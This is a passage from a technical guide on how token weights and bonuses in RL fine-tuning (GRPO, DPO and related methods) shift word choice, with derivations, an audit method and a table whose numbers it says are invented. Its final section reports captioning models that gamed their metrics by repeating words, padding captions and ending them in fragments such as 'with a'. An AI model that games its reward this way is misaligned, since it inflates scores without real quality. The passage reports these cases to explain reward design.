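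Where the weights fell affected answer quality. Starting from Qwen3-14B-Base, DATC won 49.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.4% for GRPO with uniform weights. Shuffling each answer's weights among its tokens lowered DATC's win rate to 32.6%, worse than with uniform weights, even though each answer kept the same set of weights.

These weights could also reflect a bias in the reward model towards certain kinds of words. If it scores noun-heavy answers higher, DATC may put extra weight on nouns in good answers. But training with equal weight on every token would reinforce the same answers, so a drift towards nouns wouldn't prove that the token weights were responsible. A designer can test the reward model separately by comparing its scores for pairs of answers with the same facts and about the same length, one in nominal style and one with more verbs. Scoring single words is quicker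 but less convincing, because reward models learn from whole answers. A high score for "treatment" on its own needn't mean that adding the word to a sentence raises the score.

An older way to estimate token weights is to compare two models. TIS-DPO, which Aiwei Liu and colleagues published in 2025, uses one model that tends to give good answers and one that tends to give bad ones, created through training or different prompts. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method compares the probabilities the two models give the same token after the same text. If the good model gives "may" a probability of 20% and the bad model gives it 5%, "may" looks important there, whereas "the" looks unimportant if both models give it 60%.

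The choice of contrast could matter a great deal for style. If a designer creates the good model with the prompt "be precise and professional" and the bad one with "be vague and casual", many of the largest differences between them will be in register, and the weights will fall on the words that show those differences, whatever their word class.

### How well "nouns and verbs" describes real schemes

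The only figures here that compare weights across something like word classes come from Yoon and colleagues, whose method, NFPO, was not designed to favour any class. GRPO already multiplies each token's term by a ratio, the token's new probability divided by its old one, because the policy changes slightly between generating an answer and being trained on it. NFPO also multiplies the term by the ratios of the next few tokens (three in the smaller model and seven in the larger), keeping the product of those extra ratios between 0.8 and 1.4.

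As a result, weight spreads to neighbouring words. In one maths answer, the new policy was 2.6 times as likely as the old one to write "ex", the first piece of "exponents". Every token in the preceding words, "Since the pattern repeats every 3", got the maximum extra factor of 1.4, so "the" was scaled up as much as "pattern".

The team then sorted about 3.4 million tokens from maths training into categories. For each category, they calculated the average distance between the weight and 1:

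| Category | Examples | Token's own ratio only | With following tokens (NFPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning actions | "we", "let", "can", "suppose" | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| Maths nouns and adjectives | "equation", "prime" | 0.047 | 0.102 |
| Reasoning connectives | "since", "however", "wait" | 0.056 | 0.101 |
| Function words | "the", "of", "is" | 0.038 | 0.096 |
| Other words and pieces | | 0.040 | 0.090 |
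| Formatting | brackets, line breaks | 0.022 | 0.066 |
| Single-letter variables | "x", "n" | 0.024 | 0.063 |
| Numbers and operators | "7", "half" | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| All tokens | | 0.028 | 0.072 |

Under NFPO, the figure for maths nouns and adjectives is only about 6% higher than for function words. The gap is about 23% with the token's own ratio alone. The spreading probably narrows the gap, since a noun's neighbours are often articles and prepositions.

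These figures measure how far weights are from 1 in either direction, so a weight of 0.9 counts the same as one of 1.1. They don't show that nouns got more weight than function words. The categories also don't match grammatical ones. The team counted "we" and "can", which are usually considered function words, as reasoning actions, together with verbs such as "solve".

It is therefore inaccurate to describe most of these methods as concentrating reward on nouns and verbs. The multiplier on argument values comes closest, but it applied to function calls. Entropy weights can fall on any word class, AttentionPO's top tokens include many negations and verdicts, and the content words given for DATC are only a few examples. A designer can't take these methods' results as evidence about a reward based on word class. A scheme may still favour some word classes even if its formula never mentions grammar.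 Entropy weights, for example, might favour verbs in medical answers if the model is least certain about verbs there.

### How to audit the weights

The way to find out is to count. This takes a tagger and some data that the training software can easily save:

1. Save a few hundred answers from the training run, with each answer's advantage and each token's final weight. The final weight is the number that multiplied the token's term in the update, after any clipping, masking or scaling.
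2. Run the tagger on the full text of each answer and use character positions to match tokens to words. Every token takes the class of its word.
3. Separate the answers with positive advantages from those with negative ones.
4. In each group, calculate the mean weight per token and the total weight for every word class.

When a word consists of several tokens, the designer can give each token the word's full weight or divide the weight among them. If a rule gives "borrowing" a weight of 2 and the word is two tokens, the first option gives it a total of 4. The second gives each token 1, so the total stays at 2, the same as for a single-token word like "loan" with that weight. Content words tend to be longer than function words and are split more often, so giving every token the full weight favours them more than the rule specifies.

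Contractions can also cause mismatches, because a tagger may split "doesn't" into "does" and "n't" while the language model splits it into "doesn" and "'t". A reasonable fix is to assign each token to the word that contains most of its characters. Counting negations separately also helps, since they are too rare to noticeably change the average for function words but can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

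Here is what the result might look like for 1,000 tokens from each group. **The numbers are invented.**

| Word class | High-scoring: tokens | Mean weight | Total weight | Low-scoring: tokens | Mean weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 300 | 1.20 | 360 | 280 | 0.90 | 252 |
| Lexical verbs | 120 | 1.50 | 180 | 120 | 0.90 | 108 |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 130 | 1.00 | 130 | 120 | 1.00 | 120 |
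| Function words | 350 | 0.80 | 280 | 380 | 1.20 | 456 |
| Numbers and punctuation | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 100 | 0.64 | 64 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |

Mean weight and total weight measure different things. In the high-scoring answers, verbs have the highest mean weight, so the scheme favours them most. But nouns get twice as much weight in total because there are so many of them.

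Good and bad answers must be kept separate because a combined average can hide differences between them. Function words get less reinforcement than average in good answers and more suppression than average in bad ones, even though their mean weight over all 2,000 tokens is close to neutral, at 1.01. Both effects would seem to make the model use fewer function words, but whether it does depends on which words compete with them at each position, which the table doesn't show.

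The audit should also allow for chance, since a few very large weights can move the mean of a small class. The shuffling that Hu and colleagues used can be adapted for this without retraining. The auditor can shuffle the weights among the tokens of each answer, recalculate the table, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the real mean for verbs is 1.5 and the shuffled means nearly always lie between 0.95 and 1.05, the scheme really favours verbs in that sample.

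The average weight for a word class can still hide large differences between words. Verbs might have a mean weight of 1.5 because "suppose" and "consider" have very high weights while most others are close to 1. A list of the most heavily weighted words, limited to those that occur at least 100 times, will show this, but it may require more than a few hundred answers.

When a scheme's weights depend on the policy, the audit is worth repeating at several points in the run. Zhao and colleagues repeated their measurements on later versions of the model and found that uncertainty fell with rank at a different rate. The fitted value of λ had halved to about 0.05 for correct answers and roughly doubled to 0.34 for wrong ones. The words at the uncertain end may change too.

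## Work out which way the weights push word choice

Extra weight on nouns makes them more likely in answers that scored well and less likely in answers that scored badly, so the overall effect depends on how weights and scores combine. A calculation for a single position shows whether a scheme makes nouns more or less likely, and the result depends on whether the weight acts as a multiplier, redistributes the reward or adds a bonus.

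### One choice point

Suppose a medical model has written "Check" and could continue with the content word "blood" ("Check blood pressure daily") or the function word "your" ("Check your blood pressure daily"). We call a position where either kind of word could come next a choice point. For simplicity, we assume these are the only two options, so the content word has probability p and the function word has probability 1 − p.

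The model computes probabilities from a raw score for each word, called its logit. Raising a word's logit makes the word more likely. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, give the standard GRPO update. If the model sampled the word u, the logit of each word v changes by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,A\,(\mathbb{1}[v=u] - \pi_v)$$

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, π_v is the probability of v, and the bracketed 1 is one for the sampled word and zero for all others. A token weight multiplies the whole change. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same expression with a general weight for each token.

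The content word comes up with probability p, and its logit then changes by w_c·A_c·(1 − p), leaving out the step size. The function word comes up with probability 1 − p, and the content word's logit then changes by −w_f·A_f·p. Adding the two cases, each multiplied by its probability, gives the average push towards the content word:

$$\text{push} = p(1-p)\,(w_c A_c - w_f A_f)$$

A_c is the average advantage of answers that continue with the content word, and A_f is the average advantage of those that continue with the function word. This formula and the worked numbers in the rest of the section are newly derived from the standard update.

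Suppose both words lead to equally good answers, with advantage a. The push becomes p(1 − p)·a·(w_c − w_f). This is zero with uniform weights, as it should be when neither word is better, but not with unequal weights. If p is 0.5, w_c is 1.5, w_f is 0.5 and a is +0.2, the push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = +0.05, and "blood" becomes more likely. If a is −0.2, the push is −0.05, and "your" becomes more likely.

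The advantage can be positive whichever word comes next, because it also depends on the rest of the answer. Perhaps answers that tell the patient to check something usually score well.

If one word really is better, the weights mix that information with a bias:

$$w_c A_c - w_f A_f = \bar{w}\,(A_c - A_f) + \bar{A}\,(w_c - w_f)$$

The bars are plain averages over the two words. The term with A_c − A_f reflects which word leads to better answers, and the term with w_c − w_f is the bias. Suppose answers with "your" have an average advantage of +0.3 and answers with "blood" have +0.1. Uniform weights push towards "your" by 0.05. With weights of 1.5 on "blood" and 0.5 on "your", weight times advantage is 0.15 for both words, so the push is zero and the model doesn't learn that "your" is better.

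The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two words are equally likely, 0.09 when one has a 90% probability, and about 0.01 when one has a 99% probability. The weights therefore matter most where the two words have similar probabilities, and hardly matter after "Check blood", where "pressure" is almost certain.

A rule that doubles the weights of only nouns and verbs also affects choices between content words. After "The doctor prescribed", a model might write "painkillers" or "strong". In answers that score well, the rule favours the noun over the adjective just as it favours a noun over "the". The share of nouns could then rise without much change in lexical density, because the adjectives they replace are also content words.

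### When good and bad answers cancel out

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group of answers, so the pushes of +0.05 and −0.05 cancel if these choice points are equally common in good and bad answers.

In the earlier group of four answers, the one right answer had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one had −0.58. Suppose each answer contains 20 choice points where p is 0.5 and neither word is better. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, each choice point contributes a quarter of its answer's advantage. The right answer contributes +8.7 and the wrong ones together contribute −8.7, so the total is zero. If the right answer has 30 such choice points and the wrong ones still have 20 each, the total is +4.3 and the model shifts towards content words. If the right answer has only 10, the total is −4.3 and the same weights shift the model towards function words.

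This count matters when the training software adds up the updates for all tokens. If it averages them over each answer's length, the share of positions that are choice points matters instead.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule for uniform weights. Within a group of answers, the net push on the model in a given direction is the covariance between each answer's advantage and how strongly that answer pushes in that direction. Anything that right and wrong answers share equally cancels out.

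They also ran a tagger on maths answers to see which word classes gain probability. When they trained only on right answers, most of the gain went to a "template" group of symbols, determiners and conjunctions. Ordinary GRPO, which also uses the wrong answers, shifted the gains towards nouns, verbs, and the conjunctions used in reasoning. The weights were uniform in both cases, so discarding wrong answers can change word choice by itself. However, these are changes in probability during training and don't show how the finished model writes.

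Small weights may be enough to change the direction of a style shift. Luo and colleagues, who studied entropy rather than word classes, found that with uniform weights, the updates that raise entropy nearly cancel those that lower it. A little extra weight on improbable tokens in good answers therefore reverses the direction in which entropy moves, and a larger weight mostly changes the speed. Under their assumptions, the extra weight needed for the reversal shrinks as answers get longer. If updates towards content words and function words are as closely balanced, even a weight of 1.1 on nouns could matter.

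### Weights on positions and weights on words

Some schemes give a position the same weight whichever word the model picks there. Then w_c = w_f = w, and the push is p(1 − p)·w·(A_c − A_f). If the words are equally good, this is zero for any w. A large weight makes the model learn faster at that position but adds no preference for content words.

This follows from a lemma in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025), which states that adding a number to a token's reward leaves the expected update unchanged if the number depends only on the text before that token. When both words have advantage a, the product w·a is such a number.

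*GRPO-λ* (2025) uses weights of this kind, which depend only on a token's position in the answer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its method removes one instruction from the prompt and measures how much the model's whole next-token distribution changes at each position of a finished answer. The positions that change most get the most weight for that instruction. After "Check", the words "blood" and "your" would get the same raw score because the score compares distributions rather than chosen words. But the method then divides each score by the answer's average, which depends on the words that follow, so the final weights can differ slightly.

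A weight based on the sampled word's own probability, by contrast, can differ between candidates for the same position. Suppose the model gives "blood" 80% and "your" 20%, and the scheme doubles the weight of improbable words, so only "your" gets the extra weight. With a = +0.2, the push is 0.16 × 0.2 × (1 − 2), or about −0.03, which favours "your". In prose that has already lost most of its function words, such a scheme could bring some of them back.

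Token weights can change the average update across many answers, even if they only redistribute credit within each one. The average changes if, for example, "blood" carries a larger weight than "your" wherever the model could pick either. Weights from log-probabilities can differ in this way because the log-probability depends on which word the model picks, while entropy does not. *ARCA* (2026) defends token weights on the common ground that they leave the reward alone and only redistribute credit among the tokens, which is a fair description of one finished answer. In this defence, it doesn't distinguish entropy from log-probabilities because both are available when the model samples a token.

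Weights based on word class always depend on the chosen word, so they can bias word choice. The size of the bias depends on whether good and bad answers get the same weights.

### Weights on only the good or only the bad answers

Several recent methods treat good and bad answers differently, so their effects cannot cancel. The table shows the push towards the content word when p is 0.5, the two words are equally good, and the choice points are split evenly between good answers (advantage +0.2) and bad ones (−0.2).

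| Where the unequal weights apply | Push in good answers | Push in bad answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (all weights 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All answers: 1.5 on content, 0.5 on function | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Good answers only: 1.5 on content, 0.5 on function | +0.05 | 0 | +0.025 |
| Bad answers only: 1.5 on content, 0.5 on function | 0 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| Good answers as above, weights swapped in bad answers | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

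Weighting only good answers favours the heavily weighted words, and weighting only bad answers disfavours them.

*Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and varies the token weights only in good answers. It measures how much each token's probability drops when the image is blanked out and when the question is masked. Tokens that depend on both get more weight, and the weights in each answer average 1. In below-average answers, every token gets the same penalty, so that no part of a poor answer escapes it.

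A word like "giraffe" presumably depends on the image more than "the" does, so this scheme probably favours content words. But rewarding the whole answer can also lead a model to drop function words. A study by He and colleagues examined an older method that rewards agreement among sampled answers and has no token weights. In one example, the method changed "A car" to "Car", which counted as an improvement because the test required an exact match. Of its 4,131 apparent corrections, 72.3% changed only the form of an answer that was already there.

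Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, do the opposite and weight only the rejected answers in DPO. To spare the parts of a rejected answer that are fine, their method compares the gradient of each rejected token with the gradients of preferred answers. The score s is high if pushing the token down would also damage the preferred answers. The weight is then

$$w_t = \text{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

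The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between about 0.27 and 0.73. A token with no effect on the preferred answers gets 0.5. Every token in a preferred answer keeps a weight of 1. The method scored 0.97 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering.

In this arrangement, training discourages a word less when its weight is low. If preferred answers contain many nouns, the nouns in rejected answers may get low weights, and the model will tend to keep using them. A designer who gave nouns in rejected answers extra weight because they seemed important would train the model to avoid nouns.

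Swapping the weights, as in the last row of the table, gives the largest bias. *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) uses this pattern for tokens that support the correct answer, so these tokens gain more in good answers and lose less in bad ones. The weights stay between 0.8 and 1.2, so the effect per token is modest, but nothing offsets it.

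The invented audit table for checking where weights fall had a similar pattern. Nouns had a mean weight of 1.2 and function words 0.8 in high-scoring answers, against 0.9 and 1.2 in low-scoring ones. If a noun and a function word are equally likely and equally good, and the advantages are +0.2 for high-scoring answers and −0.2 for low-scoring ones, the push towards the noun is 0.02 from the high-scoring answers and 0.015 from the low-scoring ones.

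One-sided weights don't favour particular words if they depend only on the position. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) reduces the weight of uncertain positions only in failed answers. Two equally good words at the same position lead to failed answers equally often and get the same reduction, so the weighting favours neither.

### Redistributing the reward

The calculations so far assume that the designer multiplies the advantage by each token's weight. The designer could instead split the answer's score into a reward for each token and train on those rewards with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Such algorithms usually credit a token with its return-to-go, which is its own reward plus all later rewards.

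Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, split the score by running the reward model on every unfinished version of the answer. A token's reward is the change in the score when that token is added. Suppose the score is 0.3 after "Check" and the finished answer scores 0.8 with either word:

| Next word | Score after the word | Reward for the word | Rewards for later words | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
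| "blood" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "your" | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

"Blood" gets a much larger reward of its own, but both words have the same return-to-go, so training favors neither. In general, the return-to-go is the final score minus the score of the text before the word, and that text is the same for both words.

This balance disappears if each token gets only its own reward. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* adds each token's reward to that token's advantage and leaves out the rewards of later tokens. In a reasoning step with a positive score, a token with a larger share of the credit gains more, much as it would with a multiplier. The effect is probably smaller than with a multiplier, because every token in the step also gets the full step score, and its share is added at half weight.

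The designer must also keep each word's reward from changing as later words are added. Suppose a program splits a score of 1 across the words of a finished answer, giving two shares to each noun and one to every other word. If there are ten shares before the choice point and ten after it, choosing a noun gives a return-to-go of 12/22, or 0.545, and choosing a function word gives 11/21, or 0.524. The noun has a small advantage because its extra share reduces the rewards for earlier words. The rewards still add up to 1, so checking their total won't reveal this bias.

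### Adding a bonus for content words

A bonus pays the model for every content word in addition to the answer's score. Unlike a multiplier, it changes which answers are best. If training also has a KL penalty with coefficient β, and continues until the model can't improve further, the standard solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

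Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With a bonus of 0.01 per noun and a β of 0.05, each extra noun multiplies an answer's odds by e^0.2, or 1.22, relative to an equally good answer without it. Ten extra nouns multiply the odds by 7.4.

The effect depends heavily on the KL coefficient. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* used 0.001 in its experiments, and at that value the same bonus would multiply the odds by about 22,000 for each noun. A real run would stop long before reaching this optimum, but the KL penalty would do almost nothing to limit the drift.

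GRPO can also magnify a tiny bonus when it normalises rewards. Suppose four answers are all correct and contain 40, 42, 44 and 46 nouns. Without the bonus, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With a bonus of 0.01 per noun, their rewards are 1.40, 1.42, 1.44 and 1.46. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Without the bonus, a lone correct answer in a group of four would get an advantage of about +1.7.

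The bonus and the multiplier can favour different kinds of prose. A bonus for the number of content words favours adding more of them, as in "Check blood pressure, heart rate and weight daily". It doesn't favour dropping "your" from "Check your blood pressure daily", because the number of content words stays the same. A multiplier in a well-scoring answer favours "blood" over "your" after "Check", which looks more like a shift to telegraphic style. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses for repeated steps can favour longer outputs. Rewarding the share of content words instead of their number would remove the incentive to add words for their own sake, but dropping "your" would then raise the reward.

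### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Some extra rewards guide learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this holds for extra rewards of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In potential-based shaping for a language model, s is the text so far and s′ is the text with one more token. The potential Φ is any score the designer assigns to a text, and the discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count in full. The model gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back.

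*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture by Klassen (2016), explains why the losses matter. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If they had instead rewarded changes in a potential based on the distance to the goal, with no discounting, the rewards over a full circle would have added up to zero.

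A bonus for content words seems to fit the formula. Let Φ be 0.01 times the number of content words so far, and let γ be 1. Each content word then earns 0.01 and every other word earns nothing, exactly as the designer intended. The trouble comes at the end of the answer. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over a finite sequence of N steps:

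$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i F(s_i, s_{i+1}) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential Φ(s_0) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it can't change which answer is best. The final potential Φ(s_N) can, because it depends on what the model wrote, so Grześ requires it to be zero. If an answer with 12 content words has earned 0.12, the last step would have to subtract all of it. An ordinary bonus doesn't subtract it, so it fails the condition. Subtracting it would meet the condition, but the best policy would then produce no more content words than before, which would defeat the purpose of the bonus.

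Even a bonus that meets the condition could affect style during training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers a whole episode, while PPO uses single-step rewards and sums of rewards over short horizons. If a scheme rewarded nouns and later subtracted the bonuses, the model would receive each bonus immediately and lose it perhaps hundreds of tokens later. PPO might push the model towards nouns for some time before the subtractions have much influence. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the potential should stay fixed, because the usual guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential changes with the policy.

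### Weights in preference training

Huang and colleagues multiply each token's term in DPO by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t w^+_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t)} \;-\; \beta\sum_t w^-_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t)}\right)\right]$$

Plus signs mark the preferred answer and minus signs the rejected one. Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the text before it. The function σ turns the difference between the two sums into a probability that the preferred answer wins, and training increases that difference.

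Suppose a choice point is equally common in preferred and rejected answers, and the content word follows it in a share q⁺ of the preferred answers and q⁻ of the rejected ones. If all pairs have the same influence, the push towards the content word is proportional to

$$(q^+ - q^-)\,\big[(1-p)\,w_c + p\,w_f\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is always positive, so at such a point the weights can change the size of the push but not its direction. The direction depends only on which answers use the content word more. The weights can add their own bias if the choice point is more common in preferred answers, or if the two answers have different weights, as in GAW-PO.

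Huang and colleagues derive their loss from a reinforcement learning objective in which the same weights apply to the KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\sum_t w_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right]$$

The model can move further from the reference model on low-weight tokens than on high-weight ones. The stated reason is that important tokens dominate the reward, so the model is most likely to exploit flaws in the reward on those tokens. Extra weight on content words therefore leaves function words freer to drift. With weights of 1.5 for content words and 0.5 for function words, the same change in log-probability is penalized a third as much on "the" as on a noun. The penalty thus does the least to preserve the articles and prepositions that distinguish nominal from telegraphic prose.

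Weighting the KL penalty by word class can also shift word choice by itself. An ordinary KL penalty is never negative on average, so a model that can't gain reward by changing does best by staying at the reference. A weighted penalty can be negative. If the reference gives a content word and a function word 50% each, and their weights are 1.5 and 0.5, a policy that gives them 29% and 71% has an average penalty of about −0.11β. The objective therefore favours the function word even though both words earn the same reward. Huang and colleagues base their DPO loss on an approximate solution rather than the exact optimum, so this effect mainly concerns designers who optimise the weighted penalty directly.

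### What a single choice point leaves out

Real choice points have many options. For equally good words, the push on the logit of word v becomes

$$\pi_v\,a\,(w_v - \bar{w}), \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_u \pi_u w_u$$

In good answers, training pushes up words whose weight is above the probability-weighted average and pushes down words below it. Suppose "blood" has a probability of 50%, "your" 30% and "the" 20%, with a weight of 1.5 on "blood" and 0.5 on the others. The average weight is then 1, so an advantage of +0.2 gives a push of +0.05 to "blood", −0.03 to "your" and −0.02 to "the".

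A single update can differ from this average. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that when training lowers the probability of a word from a bad answer, the logit of the most likely alternative increases the most. If "the" is the most likely alternative to "your", suppressing "your" mainly replaces one function word with another and does not change lexical density.

All positions also share the model's parameters, so training on one token affects others. Cheng and colleagues measured every token's probability before and after single GRPO updates and found that nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their own advantage. The strongest influence came from other occurrences of the same token where the model was also unsure. In one test, they left such tokens out of the update and found that including them would have raised the probability of the token under study in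 about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens. Suppressing "your" in one bad answer may therefore make it less likely after many other verbs, including in answers that scored well.

The formula leaves out the unequal weights that ordinary training applies to tokens in addition to the designer's. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) argues that the probability ratios in PPO and GRPO act as token weights and, in good answers, overweight tokens that are already probable.

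Finally, each word changes which words can follow. Choosing the noun "failure" over the verb "failed" often leads to "of the firm", which adds a preposition and an article. So a push towards nouns could produce noun-heavy prose with as many function words as before, or telegraphic prose with far fewer, depending on which continuations are already likely under the model. The formula gives the push at each choice point, but it isn't enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

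## Learn from earlier rewards that favoured content words

Between 2016 and 2020, several teams trained language models with rewards that gave content words more weight than function words. They wanted more informative image captions and news summaries and paid little attention to register. But they published example texts, and some asked people to rate the results, so their papers show how such rewards can affect prose.

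These earlier rewards seem to be the closest precedents for a content-word reward, but most of them scored a whole text, so they worked more like a bonus than a multiplier on the advantage. The models were also small recurrent networks, an older design that generates one word at a time while updating a fixed-size memory.

### Rewarding objects and relations

An image captioning model writes a sentence about a photo. The usual training data, COCO, has at least five human-written captions for each photo. Models first learn to imitate these captions, and reinforcement learning then raises their score on a measure of caption quality.

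One such measure, SPICE, breaks a caption down into objects, attributes and relations. In "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court", the girl and the court are objects, "young" is an attribute, and "standing on top of" is a relation. A caption scores well if it includes many of the items in the human captions and adds few others. Syntax doesn't affect the score as long as a program can parse the sentence.

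In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tried SPICE as a reward because it agreed well with human judgements of captions. The trained model wrote detailed captions, but they were long, repetitive and often ungrammatical. One began "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and went on to mention the bus three more times. All four captions that the paper prints from this model are exactly 30 words long, the team's cut-off, so the model apparently had not learned to end its captions.

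The paper also prints captions of the same four photos from the model trained only to imitate. A new count of the words in both sets gives this:

| | Imitation only | SPICE reward |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 38 | 120 |
| Lexical density | 53% | 46% |
| Lexical verbs | 13% | 4% |
| Articles and prepositions | 39% | 53% |

In these examples, a reward for content made the prose less dense. Verbs became rarer while articles and prepositions became more common, which is the pattern of nominal style. One likely reason is that a preposition is the shortest way to state a relation between two objects, as in "a bus on the street", and most nouns in a caption take an article. Repetition also carried little penalty, because SPICE allows duplicate items, as Elhagry and Kadaoui (2021) note in *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning*. However, four captions chosen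 to illustrate a problem are weak evidence about the average.

Liu and colleagues then added a second score, CIDEr, with equal weight, and called the combination SPIDEr. CIDEr compares the caption's phrases with those in the human captions, so strings of words that nobody would write score badly. The model trained on SPIDEr described the first photo as "a red fire truck is on a city street".

Three raters judged each model's captions for 492 photos. They rated 38% of the imitation-only model's captions "okay" or better, compared with 87% of captions written by people. The SPIDEr model's share was four percentage points higher than that of a model trained on a mix of four standard measures (BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE), although the model trained on the mix scored higher on all four.

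These ratings are weak evidence about style. The rating instructions defined a good caption by how correctly and specifically it describes the image, and the definitions didn't mention grammar. The team also left the SPICE-only model out of the rating study, so the evidence that its prose is poor comes mainly from the examples.

### Captions that end in "with a"

CIDEr favours content words indirectly, by giving less weight to phrases that appear in the captions of many photos. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) give the formula in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, which in simplified notation is

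$$g_k = \frac{h_k}{\sum_l h_l}\,\log\frac{N}{N_k}$$

Here h_k is the number of times phrase k occurs in the caption, N is the number of photos, and N_k is the number of photos with that phrase in at least one human caption. A phrase can be one to four words long. If "a" appeared in the captions of every photo, its weight would be log 1, or zero. For a word that appears in the captions of one photo in 100, the logarithm is log 100, or about 4.6.

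CIDEr puts these weights in a list and compares it with the list for each human caption using cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It does this separately for each phrase length and averages the results. The word "a" therefore adds almost nothing to the score by itself, but it still matters as part of "a clock tower". A common variant, CIDEr-D, limits the credit for repeated phrases and penalises any difference in length from the human captions. A caption that is six words too short or too long loses 39% of its score.

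In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (2018), Guo, Chang and colleagues found a serious side effect of optimising this kind of score. They used a method from *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), which reinforces a sampled caption if it outscores the caption the model would normally produce. The share of captions ending in fragments such as "with a" or "on a" rose from 0% before reinforcement learning to 46.4% after it, measured on 5,000 photos. One caption was "a tall building with a clock tower with a".

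Reinforcement learning raised the model's CIDEr score from 89.8 to 101.8, but the score fell to 96.1 when Guo and colleagues cut off the fragments. The fragments therefore accounted for almost half of the 12-point gain. A second model, which could focus on different parts of the photo, gained 10.6 points and lost 4.9 of them without the fragments.

The fragments are made up of function words, which the score discounts. They also lower lexical density, which is 44% for the clock-tower caption with its ending and 57% without it. A designer who looked only for missing articles would therefore have overlooked the main fault in these captions.

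### Why the score rewarded fragments

Elhagry and Kadaoui attribute the endings to a score that penalises short captions but gives common phrases little weight. A model can therefore avoid the length penalty by adding common phrases, which otherwise have little effect on the score. This explanation is plausible, but other results suggest that it is incomplete.

The discount on common words explains why a stray "with a" incurs little penalty, but not why it raises the score. BLEU, which doesn't discount common words, also fell from 31.2 to 30.3 when Guo and colleagues removed the fragments. Like CIDEr, it compares sequences of words, and "with a" occurs in many human captions, so both scores can reward the phrase even when nothing follows it. BLEU also penalises short captions, so its drop could come from lost phrase matches, shorter captions or both.

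A length penalty can cause padding. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, trained a more recent captioning model on Portuguese image descriptions from Instagram. The descriptions averaged 38 words and varied greatly in length, whereas COCO captions average about 10 and vary little. With CIDEr-D as the reward, the model repeated words to reach the expected length, for example "aérea aérea aérea" ("aerial aerial aerial") and "casas casas" ("houses houses").

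The padding here includes content words, so it could raise lexical density instead of lowering it. The same kind of model wrote good captions when trained on COCO, which suggests that CIDEr-D's length penalty does most harm when human descriptions vary in length. CIDEr-D gives the same penalty for a 12-word difference whether the human description has 15 words or 40. CIDEr-R, the team's replacement, allows larger differences for longer descriptions and adds a penalty for repetition. Models trained on it wrote shorter descriptions with less repetition, but since both penalties changed, the improvement can't be attributed to the length penalty alone.

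The most informative evidence concerns the marker that ends a caption. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports the same problem of unfinished sentences in video descriptions, such as "a woman is talking to a". Counting the end marker as a word when calculating CIDEr prevented most of them. Complete endings could then match the captions people wrote, none of which ended in "to a".

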